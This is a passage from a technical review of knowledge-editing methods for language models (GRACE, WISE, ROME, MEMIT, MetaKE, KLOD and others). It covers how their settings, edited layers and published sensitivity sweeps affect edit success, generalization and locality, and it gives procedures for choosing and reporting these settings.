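Blocks 2 and 4 generalized well and kept the edits and the model's original skill, at an ε of 0.1 and 3.0. With block 6, edits did not carry over to rephrasings at small radii, the model lost many earlier edits, and scores swung widely during the run at an ε of 2.0. Block 0 also generalized worse than the middle blocks.

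Increasing the radius improves generalization at the expense of memorization. At 0.1, most edits get their own entry and the model's scores on its original task stay highest. Larger radii cover more rephrasings with fewer entries, but they also cover unrelated questions. In a separate run of 1,000 inputs at block 4, an ε of 0.1 produced 547 entries that covered 60% of the held-out rephrasings. Above 6.0, the scores stopped changing.

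This 2022 result concerns a very small model, and GRACE's generalization has been weaker on larger ones. On LLaMA-2-7B, Wang, Li and colleagues measured generalization of 0.36 after one edit and 0.08 after 1,000, when edit success was still 0.93 and locality 1.00. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) ran GRACE with an ε of 1 on four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Generalization was between 0.01 and 0.06 at every sequence length from 100 to 1,000 edits.

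### Why a large initial radius stops mattering

The split rule explains part of this failure. It sets both radii to d/2, which does not depend on ε. Suppose two keys with different answers lie 8 apart. With an ε of 3, the second edit counts as separate and both radii are 3. With an ε of 10 or 500, the entries split and both radii are 4. If a third edit with another answer then arrives at a distance of 3 from the first key, the first key's radius becomes 1.5 in all three cases, and a rephrasing at a distance of 2 from that key falls outside it.

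As printed, the rule can also widen a radius, because it doesn't use the old value. However, when Wang, Li and colleagues tracked the radii through 15 ZsRE edits on LLaMA-2-7B, the radii shrank exponentially as edits conflicted. They tried initial radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500, and all four gave low generalization and high locality.

A sweep over those four values would give flat scores, but only because the setting has no lasting effect. A single run reveals this if it prints the final radii and the share of rephrasings that fall inside one. If the radii are similar for every ε, the flat scores don't show how GRACE behaves with large or small radii.

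Shrinking radii may be only part of the explanation. Wang, Li and colleagues also suspect that the last token's vector represents meaning poorly in decoder-only models such as LLaMA, whereas the T5 experiments edited an encoder.

### Radii, activation size and cosine distance

GRACE measures Euclidean distance, which grows with the length of the vectors. For two vectors of length r with an angle θ between them, the distance is r√(2 − 2 cos θ). If a prompt and its rephrasing have a cosine of 0.95, they are 0.32 apart when r is 1, 3.2 apart when r is 10 and 15.8 apart when r is 50. An ε of 1 accepts the rephrasing only when r is 1. Copying ε to a model with larger activations therefore makes the memory stricter.

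Cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, is 0.05 in all three cases. It runs from 0 to 2, so an ε of 1.0 accepts every vector within 90 degrees of the key. Zhu and colleagues ran GRACE with cosine distance and that radius. They also found that the vectors in their medical models lie in a narrow cone, with an average cosine of about 0.8 and none below zero among 1.5 million sampled pairs. If the keys at the edited layer are as closely aligned, every prompt would fall within the initial radius of every key, and GRACE would never use the add rule after the first entry.

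In one comparison on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Fang, Xie and Ran replaced GRACE's Euclidean matching with cosine matching, which raised its generalization after 1,000 edits from 0.07 to 0.33. They describe the matching threshold as fixed, but threshold values aren't comparable across the two measures, so some of the gain may come from an effectively looser threshold.

Cosine matching removes the effect of vector length, but models also differ in how crowded their vectors are. HoReN, a cosine-based successor to GRACE, needs thresholds of 0.80 to 0.85 on Llama-based models and 0.55 to 0.60 on Qwen-based ones.

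Even a radius measured on the model may need retuning. BalancEdit, another codebook method, sets each radius to (1 − α) times the key's distance to a rephrased question plus α times its distance to a black image. The scale of the activations cancels out, but Zhu and colleagues, choosing among eight values of α, still picked 0.05 for one medical model, 0.08 for another and 0.2 for two more. On HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 cut edit success after 200 edits from 0.93 to 0.495 and reduced the number of separate copies of the edited layer that held the edits from 131 to three.

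### WISE

WISE copies one weight matrix W and trains only the copy, W′. For a prompt with activations a, a router uses W′ if ‖a(W′ − W)‖ is large enough and W otherwise. To limit interference, WISE divides the edits among k shards, trains a random fraction ρ of the copy's weights for each shard, and merges the results.

The choice of layer mattered most in the ablations by Wang, Li and colleagues on LLaMA-2-7B. Layer 26 gave about 0.80 for both edit success and generalization, with a locality of 1.00. Layers 0, 1 and 31 failed, and locality fell as low as 0.096.

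The mask ratio ρ and the number of shards k have to be tuned together. The default is a ρ of 0.2 with two shards, and the best results came where ρᵏ, the share of weights that all shards train, was near 0.03. That implies a ρ of about 0.17 for two shards, 0.31 for three and 0.50 for five. Raising k to five with ρ fixed at 0.2 makes ρᵏ 0.0003, far below that value. In a sweep of k alone, the effect of a badly matched ρ would therefore look like an effect of k. The loss is modest, though. After 1,000 edits, edit success was 0.73 with five shards at a ρ of 0.2 and 0.79 with two shards at a ρ of 0.3.

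The merging rule had a larger effect. In a test with 100 edits and two shards, edit success was 0.85 with the default rule, Ties, and 0.63 with a plain weighted average. Ties resolves conflicts between the signs of weight changes.

Three margins control the router's training. The loss pushes activation scores below 5 for unrelated prompts and above 20 for edit prompts, and it pushes the two kinds of score at least 10 apart. Meeting the first two conditions separates the scores by at least 15, so the third is then met automatically. Varying the third margin between 0 and 15 can therefore change the path of training but not which solutions have zero loss. Without the router loss, locality after 1,000 edits fell from 1.00 to 0.72 and edit success rose from 0.77 to 0.84.

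WISE's default configuration preserves locality better on some models than on others. Fang, Xie and Ran used it on several models, changing only which layer they edited. After 2,000 edits, locality was 1.00 on two models, 0.81 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.08 on GPT-OSS-20B, where they had to edit an attention layer.

### Retrieval and in-context editors

A retrieval editor stores new facts as text, finds those most similar to the user's question and places them in the prompt. Its two main settings are the maximum number of facts to retrieve and the minimum similarity a fact must have to be retrieved. If an answer depends on two edits, a limit of one leaves out a fact the model needs. A high limit adds unrelated facts, which the model may use wrongly. The similarity threshold can hide the limit's effect. If no more than one stored fact passes the threshold for any question, raising the limit from one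 to ten changes nothing.

Both settings depend on how many edits the store holds, because a larger store contains more edits that nearly match a prompt but don't apply to it. Wang, Li and colleagues tested a variant of WISE that keeps several side memories and retrieves one per prompt. After 3,000 edits, it chose the right memory only about 60% of the time, and its average score was 0.73, compared with 0.82 when they supplied the correct memory.

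The similarity threshold depends on the encoder that compares the texts. If that encoder is separate from the edited model, a user can change the edited model without rescaling the threshold. Changing the encoder requires a new threshold.

### Making a complete inventory

The table gathers the settings whose effects are easiest to miss.

| Method | Setting | Published values | What can hide its effect |
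| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Learning rate | 0.0005; 0.01 | A norm bound that the first step reaches |
| Fine-tuning | Norm bound | Missing from some papers | Too few or too small steps to reach it |
| MEND | Editor's training length | Up to 100,000 iterations; one pass | Early stopping |
| GRACE | Initial radius | 0.5 or 1.0 (Euclidean); 1.0 (cosine) | Splits, which overwrite it |
| GRACE | Steps to train a value | 100 | Early stopping once the answer is right |
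| WISE | Mask ratio and shards | 0.2 and 2 | A change in one that offsets the other |
| WISE | Third routing margin | 10 | The first two margins |
| WISE | Merging rule and weight | Ties; 0.5 or 1.0 | A run that ends before the first merge |
| Retrieval | Number of facts | Varies | A strict similarity threshold |

Papers alone rarely provide such a list. *Aging with GRACE* gives the edited T5 block as block 7 in one appendix and block 4 in another. The discrepancy could matter, because the paper also reports that block 7 was far harder to edit than block 2. The WISE paper's table of settings gives a merge weight of 0.5. Fang, Xie and Ran say they follow that table but list a weight of 1.0. They also list three settings that the table doesn't include: 70 training iterations, an activation ratio of 0.88 and a merge interval of 1,000. If that interval is measured in edits, a 500-edit run never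 merges, and changing the merging rule would not affect its results.

A tester can build the inventory in six steps:

1. Save the configuration file and the exact version of the code. Print the values when the run starts, since command-line options may override the file.
2. Find where the code uses each value. A value that the chosen method never reads does not belong in the sweep.
3. Search the code for constants missing from the file, including function defaults, optimizer options, clipping limits, stopping rules, token positions and numerical precision. Include any text the code adds to prompts. WISE, for example, trains each edit with ten random sequences of ten tokens.
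4. Separate settings from quantities that the code computes during editing, such as GRACE's later radii or WISE's routing threshold, which is the lowest activation score of any edit so far. Log the computed quantities.
5. Compare the list with the paper and with at least one independent rerun, and record every disagreement.
6. Change each setting to an extreme value on a handful of edits, with the random seed fixed, and compare the resulting weights or codebook. If they are identical, either the setting is inactive or another one is masking it.

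## Choosing which layers to edit

Almost every method that changes weights requires choosing a layer to edit, and the formulas behind ROME and MEMIT don't determine which one. Their default layers come from causal tracing, a technique for finding where a model carries a fact. Researchers who edited the same facts at many layers found that tracing is an unreliable guide to which layer to edit. They also found that how much the layer matters depends heavily on which score is used.

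### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing corrupts the subject of a prompt and then tests which internal vectors can bring the answer back. It takes three kinds of run:

1. The researcher runs the prompt normally and records the vector at every token and layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example with the Space Needle prompt, where "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
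2. The researcher adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens and runs the prompt again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. The researcher repeats the noisy run but overwrites one vector with its value from the clean run, and the later layers compute as usual. The tracing effect of that token and layer is the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle".

Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of effects across the model. Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over many facts. The effects of the MLPs, the feed-forward blocks that ROME edits, were strongest in the early-to-middle layers at the subject's last token, so the team chose its default layers from that region.

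Tracing also has settings, including the noise level and the number of adjacent layers to restore together. Restoring a single MLP has too little effect to bring the answer back, so Meng and colleagues restored ten at a time. The size of this window affects where the peak appears, and therefore affects any default layer chosen by tracing. With a window of ten, the score for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, while the score for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, because there are no earlier layers. Hase and colleagues found that a window of ten therefore favours layer 5 over layers 1 to 4, and that smaller windows shift the peaks toward the first and last layers.

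### How much tracing says about edit success

To test whether tracing helps, Hase and colleagues took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They used ROME to edit each fact separately at eight layers spread through the model and at the default layer. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible rise in the new object's probability that it achieved, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

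Tracing was a poor guide to where edits succeed. At ROME's default layer, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. A regression on the layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success. Tracing alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

ROME averaged more than 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the other layers differ by less than four points. The last layer must therefore account for almost all of the 94.7% of variance that layer choice explains. This is a strong reason to avoid editing GPT-J's last layer, but it gives little help in choosing among the others.

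The finding about tracing is more robust. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points of explained variance. It added only 0.2 points for ROME even among the tenth or so of facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. This is evidence against the objection that tracing adds little because most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit affects part of them. Hase and colleagues suggest instead that information about a fact builds up across layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

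Tracing doesn't necessarily save time either. For these 652 facts, editing at all eight layers took about eight hours per method on one GPU, and tracing took about twelve.

### Measuring windows of layers directly

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) adapted MEMIT to LLaDA and Dream, two models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They moved a window of four edited layers through each model one layer at a time, then compared how edit success and tracing ranked the windows, using averages over many facts. The rank correlation was 0.98 for LLaDA but only 0.33 for Dream.

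Faulty tracing is unlikely to have caused Dream's low figure, because two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing on both models. The figure is probably low partly because edit success on Dream stayed high over a wide range of layers. When windows score almost the same, tiny differences determine their order, so tracing could rank Dream's windows badly and still lead to a layer where edits succeed.

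Park and Jo found that earlier defaults did not transfer reliably to their models, so they tested every four-layer window on 500 held-out CounterFact facts. They ranked the windows separately by edit success and generalization, then chose the window with the best sum of ranks. They left out locality because the windows with the highest locality scores tend to be those where the edit barely works.

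This rule selected layers 1–4 for Llama-3-8B, 4–7 for LLaDA, 7–10 for Qwen2.5-7B and 4–7 for Dream. AlphaEdit's default for Llama-3-8B, layers 4–8, shares only layer 4 with the selected window. Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5's weights, yet the windows for those two models share only layer 7.

The table gives scores for every window tested in a smaller sweep on three more diffusion models. Each cell shows edit success, then generalization, on 100 CounterFact facts.

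| Edited layers | LLaDA-1.5 | DiffuLLaMA | DiffuGPT-m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–3 | 0.89 / 0.48 | 0.93 / 0.57 | 0.81 / 0.41 |
| 2–5 | 0.95 / 0.57 | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.81 / 0.46 |
| 4–7 | 0.95 / 0.59 | 0.94 / 0.58 | 0.84 / 0.51 |
| 6–9 | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.91 / 0.47 | 0.91 / 0.52 |
| 8–11 | 0.94 / 0.53 | 0.86 / 0.42 | 0.89 / 0.39 |

The best window of layers to edit differs by model. Using DiffuLLaMA's best window, layers 2–5, on LLaDA-1.5 does not reduce edit success and lowers generalization by two points. Using it on DiffuGPT-m lowers edit success by ten points. The choice of window also matters more for generalization, which varies by 25 points across DiffuLLaMA's windows, than for edit success, which varies by ten.

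### Whether one layer can serve every edit

Searching for a single best layer would be of limited use if every fact needed a different one. To test this, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, applied each edit at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They used R-ROME, the version of ROME that uses the averaged key throughout, and compared the best layer for each edit with the single layer that performed best on average.

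The single layer did nearly as well as the best layer for each edit. On ZsRE, its edit success was 0.999 against 1.000 on GPT-2 XL, 0.967 against 0.969 on LLaMA2-7B, and 0.976 against 1.000 on Gemma3-12B. The largest gap in the five data sets was 7.6 points, for Gemma3-12B on WikiBio, a set of biographical passages. These losses are small, given that nobody can know the best layer for an edit before trying them all.

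The comparison somewhat favors the single layer, because Datta and colleagues chose it using the same edits they scored. When they chose it using a held-out tenth of the data instead, edit success on ZsRE fell by less than half a point on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. On Gemma3-12B, the roughly 100 held-out edits led them to choose layer 27 instead of layer 18, and edit success fell from 0.976 to 0.933.

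Good layers also transferred between data sets. Choosing the layer on a different data set instead of the target one changed edit success by 1.8 points on average. The main exception was WikiBio, where Gemma3-12B scored 0.68 with a layer chosen on CounterFact and 0.85 with one chosen on WikiBio.

The good layers tend to fall in the same region across data sets, but the best layer varies. For LLaMA2-7B, selecting a layer on held-out edits gave layers 12, 18, 3, 12 and 2 for the five data sets, and each came within a point of the best layer on the test set for that data set. The good region differs between models, so Datta and colleagues conclude that it depends on the model and hardly at all on the data.

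### Choosing a layer from gradients

Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues propose a selector that doesn't perform any edits. For each held-out edit and each layer, it computes two gradients of the model's loss with respect to the layer's weights: g for the old answer and g′ for the new one. The layer's score is the inner product gᵀg′, summed over the edits. The selector discards layers with outlying scores and picks the highest-scoring layer that remains. On GPT-2 XL, this was roughly 30 to 60 times as fast as trying every layer.

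The argument for the score is that a high score guarantees that a small change to the weights can lower the new answer's loss by a given amount δ. To a first approximation, the smallest such change has length δ/‖g′‖. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so this length is at most δG/(gᵀg′), where G is the largest ‖g‖ of any layer.

However, the exact length depends only on g′, so the argument alone supports ranking layers by the size of the new answer's gradient and ignoring the old answer. Datta and colleagues tried that simpler version on WikiBio. It matched the full selector on LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B but did far worse on GPT-2 XL, with an edit success of 0.41 compared with 0.75. The case for including the old answer is therefore empirical, and in this test the support comes only from GPT-2 XL. The cutoff for outliers is also a new setting, which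 Datta and colleagues changed for some tasks.

The next table compares the selector with tracing and with random choice on ZsRE. Each cell gives edit success, generalization and locality, in that order.

| Model | Random layers | Tracing | Gradient selector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.854 / 0.592 / 0.970 | 0.967 / 0.747 / 0.961 | 0.985 / 0.815 / 0.954 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.958 / 0.812 / 0.989 | 0.959 / 0.886 / 0.992 | 0.963 / 0.899 / 0.993 |
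| Gemma3-12B | 0.820 / 0.769 / 0.799 | 0.858 / 0.704 / 0.942 | 0.954 / 0.880 / 0.774 |

Judging by edit success alone, the choice of layer seems hardly to matter for LLaMA2-7B but to be important for the other two models. But the figures for random layers are averages over only three layers, so one bad layer can produce most of a gap. For example, two layers at 0.99 and one at 0.58 average 0.853.

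The comparison changes when generalization and locality are included. For LLaMA2-7B, random layers lose only half a point of edit success but almost nine points of generalization. For Gemma3-12B, the gradient selector's layer scores more than nine points higher than the traced one on edit success but 17 points lower on locality, so which layer is better depends on how a user weighs those two scores.

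### Fine-tuning at 160 locations

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran the widest search, reported in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*. They first changed the training order so that each pass covers all the edits, then compared locations in the model to train. In each of LLaMA3-8B's 32 layers, they tested five options: the whole layer, its attention block, its MLP, the MLP's up-projection matrix, and the MLP's down-projection matrix. They trained each of these 160 locations separately on 1,000 ZsRE edits, and did the same for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

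Edit success was close to perfect at almost every layer, but generalization varied. It peaked around layers 3 to 8, fell in the middle of the model and had a smaller second peak around layers 20 to 25. General ability, measured with school mathematics, multiple-choice exams and translation, also had an early and a late peak, but the late one was stronger. Training a whole layer or a whole MLP gave better generalization, while training a single matrix preserved more general ability.

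Because different layers scored best on different measures, Yang and colleagues prioritized general ability, reasoning that training on extra phrasings of each fact can recover lost generalization. They chose the down-projection in layer 22 for LLaMA3-8B, all of layer 23 for Mistral-7B, and the down-projection in layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B. A user who cared most about rephrased questions would probably have chosen an early layer in all three models.

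The researchers lacked the resources for a full search on larger models, so they tried two ways of reusing the Qwen2.5-7B result. One kept the layer number, 6, and the other kept the relative depth, which gives layer 19 of the 80 layers in Qwen2.5-72B. On the 32-billion-parameter model, edit success was nearly the same with the copied number (99.3%) as with the copied depth (99.4%), but general ability was 4.4 points lower with the copied number (60.3 versus 64.7). Measuring only edit success would have missed that difference. On the 14-billion model, the copied number was slightly better on both generalization and general ability.

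### Why the layer can seem both decisive and unimportant

Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, while Yang and colleagues found almost the same edit success at every layer. These results can both hold if edit success stays near its maximum at most layers and drops at a few, as ROME's did at GPT-J's last layer. Fine-tuning has fewer drops because gradient descent can fit 1,000 answers almost anywhere in the network.

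When layers all score near the maximum on one metric, that metric can't distinguish them, so the differences show up in other metrics. The best layer also depends on which of those other metrics is used. The table lists the layer that did best on each ZsRE metric in the exhaustive search by Datta and colleagues, counting layers from 0.

| Score | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
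| Edit success | 19 | 10 | 18 |
| Generalization | 17 | 6 | 40 |
| Locality | 47 | 3 | 11 |
| Portability | 29 | 12 | 22 |

Layer 47, the last layer of GPT-2 XL, had the best locality on all five data sets, probably because edits there do very little, as with ROME at the last layer of GPT-J. An edit that changes nothing leaves every unrelated answer intact, so choosing a layer by locality alone can lead to one where editing fails.

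Hase and colleagues saw a similar conflict when they checked whether an edited model still assigned a high probability to the original model's own descriptions of the subject. Editing later layers preserved these descriptions better, whereas the other scores were mostly better for earlier layers. A claim that a method is "insensitive to the choice of layer" is therefore incomplete without the score used. It also needs the range of layers, since middle blocks worked in GRACE's sweep and a later one did not.

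### A procedure for choosing and reporting layers

1. Match the task. Run the search with the same number of edits, arriving in the same way, as in the main experiment. For single ZsRE edits to Gemma3-12B, the gradient selector's layer beat the traced layer by 0.954 to 0.858. After ten sequential edits, Datta and colleagues measured 0.49 for the selector's layer and 0.65 for the traced one. Ten edits are too few to settle which is better, but they are a warning against assuming that the order will hold.

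2. Hold out edits for the search, and never report the winner's score on them as the result. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true success rate of 95% and the tester scores each on 100 edits. If the errors are independent, the best layer will score about 99% on average through luck alone. Using the same edits at every layer makes the errors correlated and the inflation smaller, but fresh edits remove it. Several hundred held-out edits are better than 100, as the four points lost on Gemma3-12B suggest.

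3. Write down the selection rule before the first run, and include more than edit success. One possible rule is to keep the layers within two points of the best edit success and within one point of the unedited model's general ability, and then take the one that generalizes best. With several scores and no fixed rule, a researcher can find a reason to prefer almost any layer afterwards.

4. Search every layer, or every window of a fixed width. A 32-layer model has 29 windows of four adjacent layers but 528 windows if the width can vary, so most testers will have to fix the width and say so. They should also state which other settings they held constant. Hase and colleagues tuned ROME's KL weight at one layer and used it at all of them, which may favour layers near that one. Retuning such settings at two or three distant layers is a cheap check.

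5. Report the whole curve for every score, including the layers where editing fails. A single best layer doesn't tell a reader whether its neighbours are nearly as good or useless. State whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1 as well. The default that Hase and colleagues call layer 6 of GPT-J is layer 5 in ROME's published configuration.

6. Count the search as tuning. Report how many layers and edits it used, and give competing methods a comparable search. Yang and colleagues chose among 160 locations for their own method on LLaMA3-8B but ran the competing methods with their official settings apart from batch size, so part of their method's lead may come from the search. If the authors of a method choose its layer afresh for each model, they can still claim that its other settings transfer, but the claim has to leave out the layer.

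## Reading the sensitivity tables that method papers publish

A paper that introduces an editing method usually includes a small sweep of the settings the method adds. Such a sweep can show that the default is a reasonable choice. Whether it shows more than that depends on how the authors ran it, and a reader can find out most of what matters by asking seven questions:

1. Which settings did the authors sweep, and which did they leave alone?
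2. How many times larger is the highest value than the lowest?
3. Did they vary the settings one at a time or jointly?
4. How many models, data sets and edits did they use?
5. Which scores did they report?
6. Did they keep the edits in the sweep separate from those behind the main results?
7. What did they conclude?

The table below applies these questions to five sweeps of three methods. SPHERE, from *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, takes another method's update and weakens the part that lies along the main directions of the weight matrix. Its cumulative ratio determines how many directions count as main, and its suppression strength determines how much of the update along them to remove. *MetaKE* refines AlphaEdit's target value by gradient descent, using a simulated weight update as feedback, so it adds two settings, the number of refinement steps and the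 refinement rate.

KLOD, the fine-tuning method of Jeong and colleagues, stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches a set threshold. The non-target weight sets how strongly training penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of all other tokens at the answer's position, and the prefix weight sets how strongly it penalizes changed predictions within the prompt.

| Sweep | Values (highest ÷ lowest) | Design | Models, data, edits | Held out? | Largest change in a score |
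| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPHERE | Cumulative ratio and suppression strength, shown only in a heatmap | Joint | LLaMA3-8B; 3,000 edits with MEMIT | Not stated | Given as gains over MEMIT |
| MetaKE, refinement | Steps 5–20 (4); rate 0.0001–0.01 (100) | One at a time | GPT2-XL, GPT-J, LLaMA3-8B; ZsRE; 2,000 edits | No | 1.12, locality |
| MetaKE, KL weight | 0.008–0.5 (62.5) | One setting | GPT2-XL; ZsRE; two groups of 400 edits | Not stated | 1.67, edit success |
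| KLOD, selection | Threshold 0.75–0.95 (1.3); non-target weight 0.4–0.8 (2); prefix weight 0.8–1.6 (2) | One at a time | Model not named; ZsRE; 500 edits | Yes | 4.72, generalization |
| KLOD, loss weights | Non-target weight 0.2–0.8 (4); prefix weight 0.5–1.5 (3) | One at a time | Llama3-8B; CounterFact; 3,000 edits | No | 12.09, locality |

### Beating a baseline and staying flat

SPHERE's two settings interact. If either is zero, the add-on leaves MEMIT's update unchanged, so a joint sweep is the right design. But the paper then concludes that SPHERE is robust because every combination beat MEMIT alone, which is a questionable inference.

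Beating the baseline at every setting requires only that the lowest score in the sweep exceed the baseline's. Flatness requires the highest and lowest scores to be close together. If MEMIT scores 5%, configurations that score 10% and 80% both beat it, but a user who picks the wrong one loses 70 points. A baseline that low is plausible because the SPHERE paper found, in a separate run of ZsRE edits on the same model, that most of the six methods collapsed well before 3,000 edits, the number used in the sweep.

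The size of SPHERE's gain depends heavily on how badly the method it is added to has failed. After 15,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit still had an edit success of 86.64 on ZsRE, and SPHERE raised it by 3.4 points. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit had collapsed to 4.37, and SPHERE raised it by 48.5 points. *MetaKE* tests SPHERE as a baseline after only 2,000 edits, when AlphaEdit still works well. On ZsRE, SPHERE scored 94.25 on LLaMA3-8B, against 94.27 for AlphaEdit, and 91.41 on GPT2-XL, against 93.52. If *MetaKE* ran SPHERE on top of AlphaEdit, which is SPHERE's default, adding it made almost no difference on LLaMA3-8B and lowered the score by about two points on GPT2-XL.

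MetaKE's refinement sweep has the opposite problem. Its scores vary little, but on one measure they still vary by more than the method's advantage. On LLaMA3-8B, locality ranges from 32.00 to 33.12 across the seven distinct configurations. AlphaEdit, which MetaKE is meant to improve, scores 32.65. Five of the seven configurations score lower than that, although one of them, at 32.61, is too close to distinguish from it. The 1.12-point range is more than twice the 0.47-point improvement in the main results.

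All seven configurations in the same sweep score at least 96.63 for edit success on LLaMA3-8B, compared with AlphaEdit's 94.27. The sweep therefore supports the claim that the improvement in edit success is robust, but the improvement in locality depends on the settings.

### Ranges that miss the steep part

With no refinement steps, MetaKE is the same as AlphaEdit, which scores 94.27 for edit success on LLaMA3-8B. Five steps, the lowest number in the sweep, raise the score to 96.64, and the default of fifteen raises it to 96.84. The lowest setting in the sweep therefore already gives about 92% of the default's gain over AlphaEdit.

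The refinement rate behaves the same way. A rate of zero would leave the target where it started and give AlphaEdit's score, but the lowest rate in the sweep, 0.0001, gives 96.63. Edit success must therefore fall by more than two points somewhere below 0.0001. A wide plateau helps anyone using the default, but the sweep doesn't show how far the default is from the plateau's edge.

Ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, often supply the zero setting that a sweep leaves out. On CounterFact, KLOD's locality is 9.15 without the non-target penalty, 35.33 at a weight of 0.2 and 47.42 at 0.8, so most of the effect lies between zero and the lowest weight in the sweep. Varying the prefix weight between 0.5 and 1.5 changes locality by only 0.72 points, but removing that penalty lowers it to 41.30, about three points below any result in the sweep. Adding the ablation result to the sensitivity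 table as a zero row requires no new experiments.

A setting can also have little effect because of how training uses it. MO-IKE, the in-context editor from *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trains a retriever to choose example facts for the prompt. For each edit, the retriever samples a group of prompts and scores each one:

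reward = [edit succeeds] − λ₁ [paraphrase fails] − λ₂ [neighbouring fact changes]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Training then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation.

Suppose four prompts all make the edit and pass the paraphrase test, but two of them change the neighbouring fact. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 − λ₂ and 1 − λ₂, with a mean of 1 − λ₂/2 and a standard deviation of λ₂/2. After normalization they become 1, 1, −1 and −1 for any positive λ₂, so multiplying λ₂ by 100 has no effect in a group like this. The weights matter only when more than one bracket varies within the group. About 92% of edits succeed with the trained retriever on Llama-3.2-3B, so groups in which only a penalty varies may be common.

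This could help explain why no component score moved by more than 3.3 points in MO-IKE's hundredfold sweep. Removing a penalty altogether had larger effects. Without the retention penalty, which protects neighbouring facts, locality fell from 57.7 to 52.0. Without the paraphrase penalty, edit success fell from 92.0 to 86.0 and generalization from 79.0 to 71.0.

Noise limits how much we can conclude from these differences. The CounterFact test set has 300 facts, so a locality score near 58% has a standard error of almost three points. The paper also reports MO-IKE's locality on Llama-3.2-3B as 57.7 in its main results but 63.4 as an average over five seeds. That gap is larger than any change in the sweep and as large as the effect of removing the retention penalty.

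### The same setting on harder edits

Jeong and colleagues swept KLOD's non-target weight twice, and both sweeps cover the range from 0.4 to 0.8. Doubling the weight across that range lowered generalization by similar amounts, 2.5 points on the held-out ZsRE edits and 2.4 on CounterFact. Locality, which the weight is meant to protect, rose by 0.35 points on ZsRE and 7.05 on CounterFact. A reader who saw only the ZsRE sweep would conclude that the weight hardly affects locality. The sweeps also differ in the number of edits and possibly the model, so the data set may not be the only cause of the difference.

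Variation between seeds helps show which changes in the ZsRE sweep are real. In the main ZsRE experiment, locality had a standard deviation of 0.33 points across three seeds. With that much noise, seven runs would span about 0.9 points on average even if the settings had no effect. The seven held-out runs span only 0.51 points, so their differences in locality could be noise. Generalization had a standard deviation of 0.47 points, so the 4.72-point change caused by the probability threshold is almost certainly real.

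The range for that threshold, 0.75 to 0.95, is wider than the ratio of 1.3 suggests, because the threshold is a probability and KLOD's loss uses its log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)]. These rise from 1.10 at 0.75 to 2.94 at 0.95, a factor of 2.7. The range still ends far below the maximum log-odds. The code caps a threshold of 1.0 at 0.999999, where the log-odds are 13.8, eight times their value at the default of 0.85.

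On CounterFact, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 1.0 increased generalization from 47.37 to 62.35 but cut locality from 44.75 to 19.48. The held-out sweep did not show this trade-off, as a threshold of 0.95 generalized two points better than 0.85 with practically the same locality. Jeong and colleagues still kept 0.85 as a balanced value away from the extremes. Choosing the threshold with the best held-out results would probably have reduced locality on CounterFact.

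### Averages that cancel out

*MetaKE*'s second sweep is unusually informative because it varies an inherited setting, the KL weight, for both MetaKE and AlphaEdit. It also separates edits by ρ, a measure of how strongly an edit's key interacts with the constraints on the update. Edits with higher ρ achieve a larger share of the intended change. On ZsRE, ρ at the 95th percentile is 48.9 times its value at the 5th, so a single KL weight is applied to very different edits.

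For AlphaEdit, raising the KL weight from 0.031 to 0.125 lowered edit success from 94.33 to 93.67 in the fifth of edits with the highest ρ, but raised it from 93.33 to 94.42 in the fifth with the lowest. The average of the two groups moved by only 0.2 points, so a fourfold change looks harmless even though the groups need different values. Across the whole sweep, edit success in the two groups varied by 1.67 and 1.50 points under MetaKE, compared with 2.41 and 3.17 under AlphaEdit, which is fair evidence that MetaKE is less sensitive. However, the published results cover only edit success, and any harm from a low KL weight would be more likely to show up in locality.

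Averaging different scores can also hide changes. As KLOD's non-target weight rose from 0.2 to 0.8 on CounterFact, locality rose by 12.1 points, but the mean of edit success, generalization, locality and general ability rose by only 2.2. Jeong and colleagues report this mean as a summary and don't use it to choose settings.

*LyapLock* (2025), a method for preserving old knowledge during sequential editing, reports that changing its setting trades edit success against locality. A combined score could make that setting look unimportant too.

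Averaging over models can also hide sensitivity. In *DeltaEdit* (2025), a study of how noise from successive edits accumulates, raising one setting improves edit success on GPT2-XL but reduces it on Llama3-8B. This may be because edit success peaks at a different value on each model, and the tested values are below the peak for GPT2-XL and above it for Llama3-8B. A table that averaged the two models could show almost no change.

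### Settings left alone and edits used twice

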